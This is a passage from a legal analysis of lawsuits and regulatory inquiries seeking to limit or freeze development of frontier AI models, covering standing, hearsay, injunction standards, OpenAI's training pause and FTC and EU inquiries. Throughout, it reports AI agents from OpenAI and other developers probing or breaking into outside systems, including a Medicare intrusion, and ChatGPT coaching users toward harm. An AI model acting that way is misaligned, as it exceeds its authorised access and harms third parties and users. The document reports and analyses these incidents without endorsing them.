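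The natural remedy for a missing report is to file it, but the plaintiffs want much more. The defendants can point out that the legislature chose disclosure over prohibition. A stricter bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Only the Attorney General can collect penalties under the act that became law.

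These points don't defeat the claim. In *Cel-Tech*, the court held that a plaintiff can't use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted, but that failing to prohibit conduct isn't the same as permitting it. The plaintiffs can cite the act's declared public policy of managing catastrophic risk, but the act gives them little reason to think that this policy requires a freeze.

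### Whether the nonprofits can sue

Until 2004, almost anyone could sue on the public's behalf under California's Unfair Competition Law. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which limits private lawsuits under that law to people and organisations that have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about.

An advocacy group can meet this requirement by showing that it diverted resources to deal with the practice. In the leading case, *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy, and the California Supreme Court accepted that time as a loss. The group must have had a genuine mission before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the spending must be separate from the cost of preparing the lawsuit.

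The four nonprofits would presumably use the same argument. A group that had to drop a planned children's safety campaign to help schools respond to rogue agents would have a good claim. A group that exists to campaign about AI might have more trouble, because a defendant could ask how its spending differed from its normal work. The plaintiffs also have to connect the loss to each company's conduct. Time spent on OpenAI's break-ins isn't obviously a loss caused by SpaceX, whose models don't feature in any incident in paragraph 1.

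The rule is stricter in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a group can't create standing just by spending money to oppose something. The defendants might therefore want to move the case to federal court, especially if the plaintiffs rely on the federal hacking law. But a federal court that finds no standing in a case moved from state court normally sends it back, so the companies could spend months on the move and gain nothing.

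### Using the executives' words

Hearsay rules usually bar out-of-court statements offered to prove that their contents are true. One major exception covers a party's own statements, including those of people it has authorised to speak on the subject. Anthropic's registration statement easily qualifies because the company filed it. Dario Amodei's remarks as chief executive should also qualify.

Sam Altman's 2015 remarks are harder to use against OpenAI, because he made them before the company existed and couldn't have been speaking for it. The plaintiffs could still offer them to show what its future chief executive already believed. Hearsay rules don't prevent that, because the plaintiffs would be using the remarks to prove his state of mind, not that the world will end. His state of mind is relevant because knowledge of a danger matters in a nuisance case, as it did in the lead paint litigation.

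"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, may be better evidence than the old interviews. In it, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The statement shows that senior people at four of the defendants think a slowdown might be needed. The companies would stress the word "if", and might argue that the employees signed for themselves.

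The plaintiffs would need expert witnesses and test results to show that the next models are likely to hurt people, because a court can admit a statement that isn't good evidence of danger.

### From past intrusions to a freeze

Section 17203 of the Unfair Competition Law lets a judge stop anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. Private plaintiffs can't get damages under the statute, so their main remedies are an injunction and the return of money or property. A California appeal court held in *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005) that a plaintiff seeking an injunction over completed wrongs must show that they will probably recur.

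If the plaintiffs ask for an order before trial, the judge will consider how likely they are to win and compare the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The California Supreme Court said in *Butt v. State of California* (1992) that a stronger showing on one factor can make up for a weaker one on the other. This rule probably gives the plaintiffs their best legal argument for early action, because no harm is greater than human extinction. They would still need some real prospect of winning, and extinction would have to be likely enough in the months before trial to outweigh the enormous and certain cost to the companies.

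The plaintiffs can easily show that unauthorised access recurs. OpenAI's agents probed or entered outside systems in several different months, during both ordinary research and hacking tests, and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta did the same during tests. A judge who found that this broke the law could order measures that each address how a known incident happened. The order could require the companies to seal their test environments, keep agents that are still in training off the open internet, monitor them continuously, and tell affected organisations within a fixed time.

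To ban more capable models, a court would also have to find that greater capability will lead to more unlawful harm whatever safeguards a company adopts. Neither the past intrusions nor Anthropic's comparisons of its successive models prove this. On the present evidence, the intrusions could justify the narrower order, at least against the companies whose models were responsible, but not a freeze.

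The size of the order doesn't by itself rule it out. In *People v. Uber* (2020), an appeal court upheld a pretrial order that would have forced Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors, which threatened the whole basis of their business. But classifying the drivers that way was itself illegal, whereas training a capable model is at most a step towards a break-in that might follow. The Uber case was also brought by public officials, and California courts give officials who enforce a statute a presumption about public harm that private groups don't receive.

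A judge might also decline to decide the claim. California courts can refuse a claim under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to settle complex policy or supervise an industry, as one did with health-care finance in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001). The freeze would require someone to decide whether each new model is more capable than its developer's best model on 12 November, perhaps across hundreds of tests with mixed results. The plaintiffs' answer, quoted by Claims Journal, is that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". That is a fair complaint about the present situation, but drug companies and aircraft makers need approval because legislators required it by law and created agencies to run the process. The comparison with those industries is therefore a better argument for a statute than for an injunction.

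### Florida, the eight states and OpenAI's pause

Two sets of state lawsuits also ask courts to limit future models, but both are against OpenAI alone.

| Plaintiffs | What they say is unlawful | Limit they want on new models |
|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits | Unfair competition by five companies, including a public nuisance | Nothing more capable than each company's best on 12 November, and no autonomous AI research towards it |
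| Florida | Deceptive and unfair practices and a public nuisance | No new models without outside oversight |
| Eight other states | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values |

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The complaint is mainly about misleading marketing and harm to users, especially children, and it names Altman personally as a defendant. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court in Highlands County to restrict new models as well (News Service of Florida, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). He argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology, according to the summary in Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November.

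Reports differ on the requested limit. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes a temporary injunction against building new models without "independent guardrails" and against letting minors use ChatGPT. *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026) says new models would need third-party approval. The difference matters because a body that must approve a model can block it, which a body that provides oversight may not be able to do. Either version would let development continue under conditions, so it would be easier for a judge to grant than the nonprofits' cap.

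Florida also has an easier time getting into court. State law authorises its attorney general to enforce the consumer statute in the public interest, so the state doesn't have to show diverted staff hours. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that OpenAI lost a procedural fight when a federal judge found no jurisdiction over state consumer claims that rest on violations of a federal law. Florida had prepared for this dispute by expressly disclaiming any federal claim. The ruling doesn't bind a court in California, but it suggests that the nonprofits could base state claims on violations of federal law and still stay in state court.

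The weakness in Florida's case is that the remedy it seeks is a poor fit for the wrong it alleges. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, a court would usually order it to stop misleading them. According to Downing, the September motion uses OpenAI's own safety warnings as evidence. This helps connect a consumer case to future models, but it has the same problem as the nonprofits' quotations.

The eight states, which sued in October in courts across the country, also want financial penalties. For self-improving models, their condition might be stricter in practice than a freeze, though it looks milder. No developer can currently "ensure" that a model is aligned, so if a judge read the word literally, the condition would amount to a ban with no obvious way to lift it. But a judge could also read it as requiring reasonable evidence, which OpenAI could at least try to provide. The states also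 have to explain why a chatbot's dangerous advice to a teenager justifies limits on AI research.

OpenAI replied to Florida that it had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards. Downing reports that the pause began the week before the motion, so the motion didn't cause it, although the lawsuit was nearly four months old by then. Wheatley (2026) adds in *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* that the company had scrapped a new model.

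The pause could help either side in court. OpenAI can argue that a court order is unnecessary because it has already paused voluntarily. The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI may resume whenever it decides its own safeguards are good enough, and that the pause shows a company can stop training without collapsing. But a short stop by one company is poor evidence about the effects of an indefinite one. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wants policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". That objection is reasonable against Florida's motion but weaker against a lawsuit that names five companies.

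Companies that agree to slow down together risk antitrust suits. In another case, AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. American antitrust law generally protects people who jointly petition the government, so the July statement alone may be weak grounds for the claim. But the suit gives cautious companies a reason to prefer a slowdown imposed by a court or legislature to one they arrange themselves.

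Individuals have tried to stop AI through the courts before. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident describes asking a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show legitimate safety measures.

### What the official inquiries could reveal

Regulators may obtain facts that the nonprofits don't yet have. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report, on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents on safety incidents. These demands work much like subpoenas. The commission had already confirmed a broader investigation of these and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

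The most useful documents for the hacking claim would show when OpenAI learned of the Medicare intrusion. If someone there saw it in June and let the agents continue, the plaintiffs would have most of the evidence of knowledge they now lack, but if nobody noticed until September, they would be left with a case about poor monitoring. Internal incident lists could also show which incidents make up the "thousands" in paragraph 1, and whether serious events became rarer or more common per task as models improved.

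The commission keeps most of what it collects confidential during an investigation, so the nonprofits can't read the files. Facts would become public if the commission sued or announced a settlement. The plaintiffs could also request the same documents directly from the companies, but only if their case reaches discovery.

The European Union's AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations. Legal experts dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report. One likely reason is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and several of the worst incidents involved models that the companies had never released. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The AI Office could argue that a test became real-world testing once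 the agents reached other people's computers. The companies could answer that they had never meant to test anything there.
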